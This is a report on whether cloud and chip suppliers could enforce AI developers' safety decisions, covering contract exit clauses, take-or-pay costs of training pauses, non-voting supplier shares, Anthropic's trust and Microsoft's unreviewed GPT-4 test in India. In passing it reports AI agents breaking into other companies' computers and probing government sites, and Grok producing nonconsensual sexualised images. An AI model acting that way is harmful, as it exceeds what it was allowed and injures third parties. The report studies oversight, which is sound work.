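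If the condition is real, it is the only publicly stated right of a compute supplier to cut off a frontier developer on broad safety grounds. But it was not in the press release, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether it was in the contract. A short summary of the agreement in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers the monthly fee, the term, Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, and either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice, but does not mention a safety condition.

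Nobody has published a test for harm to humanity either. It could mean a cyberattack, mass unemployment or answers that Musk dislikes. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide for himself and called the condition a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk's earlier remarks make that a fair worry. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported that on 12 February he accused Claude of hating several groups, including white people, Asians and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". He welcomed Anthropic as a tenant three months later.

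Musk's questions to Anthropic's staff have some value, because few suppliers claim to have examined a customer's safety work before renting to it. But he also had commercial reasons to reach a favourable answer. Analysts told Roytburg that SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted a well-known AI customer, and Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to another data centre.

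Even if SpaceX used the condition sincerely, this would probably not be enforcement as this report defines it. The standard would be Musk's view of harm rather than Anthropic's safety policy or a board decision, so Anthropic could lose the chips while following its own rules or keep them after breaking one. The condition is closer to an acceptable use policy with one very broad rule. It would become enforcement if SpaceX threatened to take back the chips unless Anthropic obeyed its own policy.

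### Why SpaceX would not need a safety reason

The right to cancel on notice has changed, or been described differently, several times. The registration statement includes it without mentioning a minimum period. Musk later described a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day right of cancellation, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The companies signed further agreements and amendments up to October. According to Anthropic's prospectus, neither side can now cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either side may cancel with 90 days' written notice.

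Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the contracts would end in late April and late June 2027 if SpaceX gave notice as early as possible. SpaceX would not have to define harm, prove that Claude had caused any, or give Anthropic a chance to correct the problem, and a court would ordinarily have no reason to examine SpaceX's motives. A safety clause would therefore add nothing to SpaceX's power to leave at that point.

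Such a clause would matter more during the initial periods, when SpaceX cannot give notice. It would also matter in an emergency, because a model could continue doing damage during the 90-day notice period. Without a clause, SpaceX would need other grounds for an immediate cutoff, such as a breach of contract or a legal order. If it had none, acting on Musk's post might itself breach the contract.

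A supplier with the right to leave without cause can also leave for ordinary business reasons, and Musk has openly given one. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him as writing, "I thought we might need the compute back at some point." He added that the deal might be renewed at a higher or lower price or might end. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and promised Anthropic a reasonable off-ramp. SpaceX could also take the chips back to train Grok while publicly citing safety as the reason.

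If SpaceX cut off a developer's service, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the motive was safety or commercial. It would help to know whether SpaceX had named the safety problem beforehand, allowed time to fix it and offered to restore the service afterwards. Sending the chips straight to Grok would suggest a commercial motive.

SpaceX's lease to Google is further evidence that the exit clause is a business term. Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips, and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Google could also leave, or take fewer chips at a lower fee, if SpaceX missed a delivery deadline by more than a month. SpaceX apparently wants to be able to take its machines back from any large customer.

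The right to exit also protects Anthropic. If SpaceX demanded that it weaken a safeguard, Anthropic could refuse and leave, provided it could find the capacity elsewhere. Neither side has used this right so far, and Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice. An unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on 11 November. It said the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

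Gene Munster, an investor, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He told Roytburg that his remaining doubt was less about the provision than about who was in charge. That seems right, since the contract leaves SpaceX's decision almost entirely to its management's judgement.

### Contracts that are hard to leave

Most of Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot be cancelled except for a serious breach that the party at fault has failed to correct, Infobae reported, citing Data Center Dynamics. Anthropic must also pay for a minimum amount of service, even if it doesn't use it. It can get out of its commitment to Amazon only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Explained*. The Microsoft commitment has a similar exception for Microsoft's "uncured material breach", according to the draft prospectus quoted by CNA.

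A material breach is a failure serious enough to deprive the other side of much of what it bargained for. A plausible example would be an Amazon data centre staying offline for months. "Uncured" means the party at fault had a chance to fix the failure and didn't.

These reports mainly cover how Anthropic could end the contracts. They include much less about when a supplier could suspend or terminate the service if Anthropic were at fault. Amazon, Google and Microsoft probably keep some right to do so, because suppliers normally protect themselves against customers who don't pay or who misuse the service. Anthropic warned investors of what would happen if a third party "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its computing supply, but prospectuses contain many such warnings, so this one does not prove that a particular supplier has the right to do so.

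A supplier would need a basis in the contract to terminate it over a broken safety policy. The contract might require Anthropic to follow the policy, in which case a serious violation could be a breach. A promise to obey the law could also be enough if the law required developers to follow their published policies. Without such a term, Anthropic could abandon its safety policy without breaching the contract, and a supplier that cut it off for doing so would risk being in breach itself.

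Long commitments make it harder for a supplier to withdraw on principle, but they also protect a cautious developer from a supplier that loses patience. If Anthropic's board halted a large training run, Amazon could not object as long as Anthropic kept making the minimum payments, but SpaceX could decide it prefers a less cautious tenant once the initial contract periods end.

Contracts with minimum payments can also tie a board to a supplier that has worked against it. If Amazon offered jobs to Anthropic's researchers during a dispute, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's staff in 2023, Anthropic would still owe Amazon the minimum payments unless the offer counted as a material breach.

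### Precise conditions for chips and vague ones for safety

The companies' lawyers can write exact conditions when they want to. Mint reported that Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of financing in instalments, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a specified level of computing capacity. Google's right to leave its SpaceX lease depended on a number of chips and a date. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI limited the computing power Microsoft could use with OpenAI's technology.

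In April, SpaceX signed a compute agreement with Cursor, an AI coding company, along with an option to buy the company. If SpaceX ended the option agreement, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred service fees. SpaceX discloses no comparable fee in its summary of the Anthropic lease.

"Appropriate safety guardrails" and "harm humanity" are much looser than any of these, though the full contracts may define them better. Safety is harder to measure than chips, and companies may prefer vague wording because it lets both sides announce a commitment without accepting a risk. A contract could still set a precise condition without measuring safety, by tying it to a date or a document. For example, the supplier could release the next block of chips only after receiving an outside audit.

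### What remains unpublished

OpenAI announced its 2025 and 2026 agreements with Microsoft in short lists of terms. Outsiders do not know how the 2025 agreement defined AGI, who would have chosen the panel, or whether the guardrails on post-AGI models still apply. Without these details, they cannot tell how much of the board's old power is left.

The public does not know whether Musk's condition appears in the SpaceX lease or whether it allows an immediate cutoff. For the Amazon, Google and Microsoft contracts, the public does not know what counts as a breach by Anthropic, how much warning the supplier must give, or whether the contracts require Anthropic to follow any safety policy. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, and the public knows even less about those terms.

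The most prominent redaction in Anthropic's prospectus was the total of its computing and infrastructure commitments. The 26 October version concealed this figure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. An amended version on 10 November gave the total as about $900.9 billion. The figure helps investors but does not show who could switch off a training run.

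### What a usable safety clause would need

A contract could require a cloud provider to suspend a specified group of machines when it received a signed decision from a named body within the developer, such as the board or a safety committee. The machines would stay off until the same body lifted the suspension. The provider would not have to judge safety itself. Companies already run bank accounts this way when they require two signatures for a large payment, and the bank doesn't have to decide whether the payment is wise.

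Such a clause would solve much of the problem of the two letters from the board chair and the chief executive, because the provider would know in advance whose instruction counted. The contract could also protect the provider from a claim for damages if it followed a properly signed decision, and require the developer to keep paying while the machines were idle.

The developer would need the same clause in each of its large contracts, or managers could move the run to another supplier. The clause would not cover chips in the developer's own buildings. Executives, who usually negotiate with suppliers, would also have to agree to give their board a switch that could be used against them. Some might accept it to reassure investors or regulators, but there is no sign that any has.

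The clause would also have to be hard to remove. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the AGI terms twice in six months, and a safety clause that their managements could delete would offer little protection in a crisis. The contract could require the named body's consent to any change. Even then, a board might agree to remove the clause after its members changed, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

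## How money and voting rights shape a supplier's choice

A compute supplier with no contractual duty to uphold a developer's safety rules will probably act in its own financial interest. Safety governance works by stopping or delaying things such as training runs and launches. Anthropic has promised its main cloud providers years of payments whether or not it uses the machines, so a short pause would cost them little as suppliers. They have more to lose as resellers of Claude and as shareholders. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no general votes, so neither company can vote to oppose or defend Anthropic's safety bodies.

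### What the developers have promised to pay

Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion of commitments, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that a week earlier Anthropic had estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments, which it left out of the total because the contracts fixed no amount.

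The figures for individual suppliers rose between the confidential draft and the public filings. Observer took the draft figures from a Reuters report. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figures filed on 26 October, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives those filed on 2 November.

| Supplier | Confidential draft | Filed 26 October 2026 | Filed 2 November 2026 | Contract period |
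|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1bn | $114.5bn | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110bn | $110.0bn | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | $44.9bn | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5bn | Up to $120.5bn | No change reported | Into 2029 |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft figures are minimums, while the SpaceX figure is a maximum that Anthropic will pay only if neither side ends the deal early. SpaceX disclosed the first public figure in a filing on 20 May. Anthropic was then due to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later agreements raise the monthly fee to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

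Sean calculates that the three cloud minimums together average roughly $34 billion a year. SpaceX alone would receive about $37 billion a year, at $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic's biggest annual bill among the four suppliers may therefore go to the only one that can soon leave on 90 days' notice. But a single customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. Cutting Anthropic off over safety would cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue, unless it needed the chips itself or had another customer waiting.

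OpenAI has made commitments of similar size. In October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft. The next month it announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon, which the two companies expanded by $100 billion in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would also buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. These commitments are known mainly from announcements and press reports, which lack the detail on shortfalls and exits that Anthropic gave its investors, so the worked example below uses Anthropic's contract with Amazon.

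### A month without training

Anthropic has a take-or-pay commitment to spend at least $110 billion on capacity from Amazon over 120 months, an average of about $917 million a month. If it spends less than the minimum, it pays Amazon the difference, subject to adjustments and exceptions.

Suppose Anthropic's board halts all training on Amazon's machines for one month. Let *t* be the share of the capacity that training had occupied, and *m* the share of the freed machines that Anthropic can move to serving customers. The cost of the machines left idle is then

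$917 million × *t* × (1 − *m*).

| Training's share of the capacity | None moved | Half moved | 80% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $275m | $138m | $55m |
| 50% | $458m | $229m | $92m |
| 70% | $642m | $321m | $128m |

Amazon receives $917 million in all nine cases. Anthropic pays what it would have paid anyway, but gets nothing for the part shown in the table.

The lower rows are probably closer to Anthropic's real position, since serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. It is harder to guess how much compute the company could move. Anthropic has been short of computing power, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links its third-quarter loss to capacity it obtained on short terms. A developer in that position could use some of the freed machines instead of renting more, but engineers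 would need time to set them up for customers, and a month may be too short.

These contracts also grow over time, which an even monthly average does not show. The supplier gets paid as it delivers capacity, so a pause in 2026 would leave fewer machines idle than one in 2030. It is also unclear from the reports over what period Amazon measures a shortfall. If it does so once a year, Anthropic could train more after the pause and recover some of the cost.

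Anthropic's minimum payment would cover only part of the revenue Amazon would lose if Anthropic paused training. For example, Anthropic might normally spend $1.2 billion a month, half of it on training, with Amazon billing by usage above the minimum. A month without training would cut Anthropic's usage to $600 million. Anthropic would still owe the $917 million minimum, so Amazon would lose $283 million in revenue instead of $600 million. Amazon might recover a little of that because idle chips use less electricity.

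Anthropic could afford such a pause even across all its suppliers. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or about $3.3 billion a month. If training took half of that and Anthropic moved half of the freed machines to other work, a month's pause would waste about $820 million. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, before it sold any shares to the public. The commitments give a board a reason to keep a pause short, but they would not force it to give in after a month.

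### What the supplier can still lose

Cloud resale made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. The Hindustan Times reported that the fees Anthropic paid to its sales partners, which include the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. This suggests the cloud providers keep up to about a third of the revenue from these sales, although the exact rates are not public.

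A pause reduces these sales if it delays a new model. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. If a month's delay cost a tenth of a month's sales, revenue would fall by about $565 million. About $271 million of that would have come through the clouds, which together would lose about $90 million in fees if they charge one third. The clouds might lose less, because a customer who gives up waiting for Claude may rent a different model on the same cloud. Anthropic would lose the remaining $475 million or so and would also pay for the idle machines.

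The suppliers' shares in Anthropic are a much bigger financial exposure. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the November 2026 share sale and Google owned 13.4%, not counting extra shares that the banks could sell. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.1 trillion and Amazon's stake around $160 billion. If the share price fell by 1%, Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's average monthly minimum payment.

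A pause might not lower Anthropic's share price. Investors might punish the delay, or they might be glad that the company had avoided something worse. Suppose a pause lowers Anthropic's value by 1% but removes a 5% chance of an accident that would have destroyed more than a fifth of it. On average, shareholders gain from that pause, so a rich supplier that plans to keep its shares for years should want the board to order it and the chief executive to comply.

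The same calculation leaves out harm that doesn't affect the share price. If a model helped a criminal and nobody traced the crime to Anthropic, Amazon's stake would be worth as much as before. An expensive pause to prevent a remote disaster would look bad to a shareholder, even if the public would gladly have paid for it. Owning shares therefore gives a supplier a reason to support some safety decisions, mostly those a careful businessperson would have made anyway.

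Some of the suppliers' promised financing also depends on growth. Amazon's further $15 billion is tied to Anthropic's computing capacity, and Zinner reports that Google may defer money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. The chip company AMD ties its purchases of Anthropic stock to the delivery and deployment of its chips. Anthropic receives no money under the reported conditions for passing a safety test or keeping a promise to pause.

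A long pause could prevent Anthropic from receiving the remaining money from Google and AMD. That is a weak threat for now, because after the share sale Google had up to $10 billion left to provide and AMD up to $2.5 billion, while Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale.

Broadcom has more financial ties to Anthropic than most suppliers do. It leases equipment to Anthropic under obligations of about $161.2 billion, offers a loan to help cover the lease payments, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. It would continue to collect lease payments through a pause. But if the pause lasted so long that Anthropic struggled to pay, Broadcom's lease income, loan and shares would all be at risk, and it would probably press for a restart. Minimum-spend commitments to cloud suppliers have the same weakness, because they protect the supplier only while the customer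 can pay.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026, but none of the pauses closely matches the example. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers, for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

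In September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it act through other software. OpenAI set no end date and, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), would resume training only when it was confident in its extra safeguards.

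Anthropic's delay of more than a month covered only the early training of one new model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company also reported pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

These pauses stopped only particular kinds of work, so the idle share of either company's machines was probably smaller than in the lower rows of the table. Reinforcement learning is also similar to serving customers, so machines used for it may be fairly easy to move to that work. OpenAI's September pause is an exception because it also limited running the company's most capable models. Neither company has published how many chips stood idle or what the pauses cost.

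There is no public report of a supplier objecting to any of these pauses, helping with one, or changing its terms because of one. That fits suppliers' financial incentives, since a supplier that is still being paid has little reason to object. But suppliers may not have known about a pause until it was over, or they may have complained privately.

The suppliers' purchases in November are slightly better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* reports that Anthropic disclosed its month-long pause in the October prospectus and warned that it may delay training or restrict releases when its safety measures fall short. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and two other chip companies then bought $26 billion of its stock, so they evidently did not think the pause had ruined the investment. They might feel differently about a year-long halt, but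 Anthropic has given them some reassurance about that. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus says that Anthropic will not slow the pace of AI on its own and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### Large shareholders without votes

Anthropic has issued its business partners a separate class of stock, Class N. It carries the same claim on profits as the Class A stock sold to the public, but no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google hold Class N, and all seven companies in the November private sale bought it. Google had no votes before the share sale either. Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 Cap Table* cites court papers, reported in early 2025, showing that Google held about 14% of Anthropic with no board seat and no right to send an observer.

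The suppliers' agreements also cap their ownership, at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, but each company can waive its own cap. Amazon's 14.6% of the outstanding stock already exceeds its cap, possibly because the agreement measures ownership differently. Caps that the suppliers can waive are weak protection, so the suppliers' lack of votes is more important.

Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. A supplier that disliked a safety decision could therefore sell its shares, and the buyers would get votes that the supplier never had. A sale by Amazon or Google would probably depress the price and worry employees who own stock. But the seller would lose a lot of money, and the new votes would be only part of the 49.9% of the general vote that all Class A holders share.

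Non-voting stock has a drawback for safety. It keeps Amazon from joining impatient investors in a vote against Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it also keeps Amazon from voting to protect the trust. If Amazon wanted to help the trust resist the company's managers, it would have to use its contracts, its money or a public statement.

### How the trust, the founders and the employees check one another

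The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through its own type of stock, Class T, and can remove them. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's power over the board would grow in stages to a majority. Zinner reports that the trust has held its rights to four seats since February 2026. One of the four needs an additional approval.

Shareholders fill the other three seats in a general vote, which Anthropic's seven co-founders control. Their jointly owned company holds a single Class F share that has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all public investors combined. Each founder has one vote inside that company, so any four can decide how to use the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

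The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to act through directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If Dario Amodei restarted a training run that the board had halted, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss him. If they refused, the trust could replace them, though the seat that needs an extra approval might be slow to fill. If that seat's holder sided with the founders' three directors, the trust's side would lose four to three.

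By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders need the employees' help to overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders will receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. An employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. The employees therefore have real power in a serious dispute.

Outsiders had worried about such an override for years. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who helped design the trust wrote that experts in AI and ethics would gain the power to elect most of the board. A critic replied in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The 2026 prospectus resolves part of this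 uncertainty by showing that an override exists but that ordinary investors and suppliers do not control it.

A supplier without votes could still affect the result through the employees. OpenAI's staff helped defeat its board in November 2023 after Microsoft offered them jobs. Suppose Anthropic's trust and founders were in conflict over a halted model, and Google, which has no votes, offered jobs to every researcher who wanted to continue the work. Those employees could leave for Google if the trust won, which might make them bolder in voting against it.

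The trustees are fairly well protected. The trust is meant to have five, although one place was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. They notify the board's nominating committee first, but no report describes the committee as having a veto. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require its members to be independent directors, but a company under this kind of control is exempt, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

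The balance will change when most of the founders have gone. The Class F share and the employees' stock will then end, and the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, making it harder to replace all the directors at once. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Under this structure, more people might write to a supplier in a crisis. Besides the chief executive and the board, the supplier could hear from the board's safety and risk committee, and from the trust and the founders' company, which each have some formal authority. A supplier that waited for a board resolution might wait days or weeks if the trust was replacing directors at the time.

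### Influence without votes

After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's new board gave Microsoft, a supplier to the company, a non-voting observer's seat, which let it attend board meetings and see confidential papers. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that it no longer needed the role and that the new board had made good progress. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time, which gave Microsoft another reason to leave.

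Microsoft remained one of OpenAI's largest owners after the October 2025 restructuring, with a stake of about 27%. But the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appoints OpenAI's directors, so Microsoft's stake does not let it choose the people who would order a halt.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether partnerships between cloud suppliers and AI developers amounted to mergers. Under British law, it may review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, or that turns such influence into control. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. The CMA noted that OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing power. It therefore treated compute as a source of influence separate from votes.

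The CMA reached a different result for Anthropic, finding in November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over the company. It had closed its inquiry into Amazon two months earlier because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal tests, so that decision is poor evidence of how much influence Amazon had. Both decisions are also dated, because Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon have since grown to more than $230 billion, and the two companies together own over a quarter of its stock.

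FTC staff described the contracts in more detail in a January 2025 report. Cloud companies had obtained rights to be consulted, to receive information and to limit a developer's dealings with others. Developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff worried that these terms made it harder for developers to switch clouds, and that the cloud companies were learning technical and business secrets. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

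Both authorities were looking for harm to competition, and neither asked whether a cloud company would use its influence to uphold a safety decision. A supplier that wants a new model on time could use the same influence, including a right to consult, to hurry a launch. The evidence from 2023 suggests that commercial worries come up first.

But consultation and information rights also address one of the main excuses for inaction, that the supplier did not know. A supplier's observer at a board meeting would hear the directors vote to halt a training run, and could have the supplier's lawyers ready before the chief executive's letter arrived. If a competition authority banned these rights to protect smaller rivals, the supplier would learn about the halt from the newspapers.

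## What suppliers did when safeguards failed or were loosened

Microsoft once had a stronger position than an observer's seat, which gives a supplier some warning of a safety dispute. From 2021, it and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release, so Microsoft knew the rules and had a formal role in applying them. In 2022, Microsoft nevertheless tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

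In 2026 suppliers had other reasons to act. Grok produced sexualised images of real people, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computers, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. No available evidence shows that a supplier suspended a developer over any of these events, although cloud providers have cut off other kinds of customer. For each event, the useful questions are whether the supplier knew, whether it had a right to act, what it did and what it stood to lose.

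### What the Deployment Safety Board could decide

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its first release or before someone built it into a product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. Several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. Microsoft then carried out its own safety review of the finished product.

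The description omits who sat on the board, how it voted and whether it could block a launch. Other accounts treat its approval as necessary. Toner, for example, complained that the board had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements. These accounts suggest that the board was not purely advisory and could probably refuse approval, though no example of it doing so is available.

Even with a veto, the board would have depended on the two companies to submit their models to it. It was meant to keep either company from moving too quickly, but both wanted to ship products.

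### The test in India

In November 2022 a user apparently complained on Microsoft's website about a strange chatbot called Sydney. Hardly anyone noticed the complaint until February 2023, when Microsoft had launched its Bing chatbot in the West and users there were reporting the same behaviour. Fortune (2023) reports that Ben Schmidt, a data specialist, found the complaint and the AI critic Gary Marcus publicised it. Schmidt thought Microsoft had first tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia.

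At most, Microsoft's replies to reporters accurately described how the chatbot began. Microsoft told Semafor that it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". It similarly told Futurism's *Beta Busted* that the tests had begun more than a year earlier. Neither statement identified the model that people in India were using in November 2022.

Microsoft published a description of the safety board on 26 October 2023, three weeks before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. It said that Microsoft and OpenAI had tested Bing Chat extensively before a "limited release preview". That may well be true of the February 2023 preview, but this description also did not mention that an earlier group of users had received GPT-4 without the joint review.

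In 2024, Microsoft admitted that it had tested the unreleased model in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told the New York Times about the test, and Microsoft at first denied it, as Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, recalled in a letter to Altman. Their letter called the body "OpenAI's safety board", which makes it look as if Microsoft broke only a customer's rule, but it also broke one of its own.

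The test bypassed the joint safety board, and the OpenAI directors above it had no chance to object beforehand. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, the directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had not mentioned the test at the meeting.

This undermined the board's review, whatever Microsoft intended, because a review before release cannot protect users who get the model before the review happens. In Microsoft's defence, the test seems to have been small, there is no available evidence that it seriously hurt anyone, and the people running it may not have thought that an early version in a limited trial counted as a release. Microsoft also believed in public testing. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said of new products in February 2023, "You have to get it out and test it with people," according to the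 NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. That is a reasonable way to improve a search engine, but Microsoft and OpenAI had set up their board on the opposite principle, that models should be reviewed before people use them.

Microsoft did all this as the maker of Bing and did not need to change OpenAI's computing supply. A company that only rented out machines would have had no product to put the model in, so the India test is evidence about suppliers that also sell the developer's technology, as Amazon and Google do with Claude.

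### When the developer urged caution

Before the Bing launch, caution seems to have come from OpenAI, the developer, rather than Microsoft, its supplier. OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to its search engine, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched anyway. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a delay, since Bing would compete with ChatGPT, but users' experience with the Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, suggests that the warning was sound.

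The positions may later have been reversed. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati's testimony, as reported in Futurism's *Under Oath*, supports at least the allegation of a false statement, for one new model. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra notes that he was giving an opinion on facts the lawyers asked him to assume.

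If a model did skip the joint board, Microsoft was well placed to notice because its staff took part in the reviews. It could have enforced the review requirement directly, without restricting access to chips, by refusing to sell the model on Azure until the board had reviewed it. No available evidence shows that Microsoft objected. It may have believed that the lawyers had cleared the release, as Murati said she had been led to believe.

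Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during the 2023 crisis, signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. She told the jury she did so because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her remarks come from a Business Insider report reposted by Sarkari Forms. They are one employee's opinion, and an unusual one, because the letter is usually read as a vote of confidence in Altman.

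### Grok's sexualised images

Around the turn of 2026, users of Musk's social network X got Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, including some of children. The use policy of Grok's developer, then called xAI, prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. xAI was therefore failing to uphold its own rules, and the evidence was public, so its suppliers could not claim to be unaware.

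Microsoft and Oracle had offered Grok models to their cloud customers since 2025, and Nvidia sold xAI its chips, but none of the three had an easy way to stop the images. xAI relied mainly on its own data centres in Memphis, so Grok would probably have kept working on X even if Microsoft and Oracle had closed all of xAI's accounts. Nvidia could have withheld future chips, but xAI would still have had the ones it was already running.

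Suppliers could still have put pressure on xAI's business. A cloud provider can drop a model from its catalogue or add safeguards to it. Microsoft had already done this with Meta's Llama 2, turning on its own content filters by default when customers ran the model on Azure. In August 2025 The Verge reported that Microsoft was giving only selected customers access to Grok 4 at first, because Grok had praised Hitler on X and Microsoft's own tests had produced ugly results. Microsoft was protecting Azure's customers, and would presumably have done the same if xAI had never written a policy. But the episode shows that a reseller can delay a model's wider release on its platform because of its own test results.

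It is unclear whether Microsoft or Oracle changed anything in January 2026. On 6 January, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion and named Nvidia as an investor. Nvidia had probably agreed to invest before the worst of the publicity, but it did not publicly attach any condition about Grok's images to the money.

By late April, in the first week of Musk's trial, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had used the images against him, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Axios suggested that they might be saving them for later, or avoiding them because the law on what chatbots do is so unsettled. Microsoft sells chatbots too, and might not want a jury to get used to blaming a company for their output. However, its courtroom tactics are poor evidence of what it said to xAI about Azure, and a private warning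 would not have come up in testimony about OpenAI's nonprofit.

The visible pressure came from governments and lawmakers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then added further restrictions. Targeting app stores was sensible because removing an app would have affected the product people were misusing, while removing Grok from Azure would mostly have affected businesses that were not making the images.

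### Agents that broke into other companies

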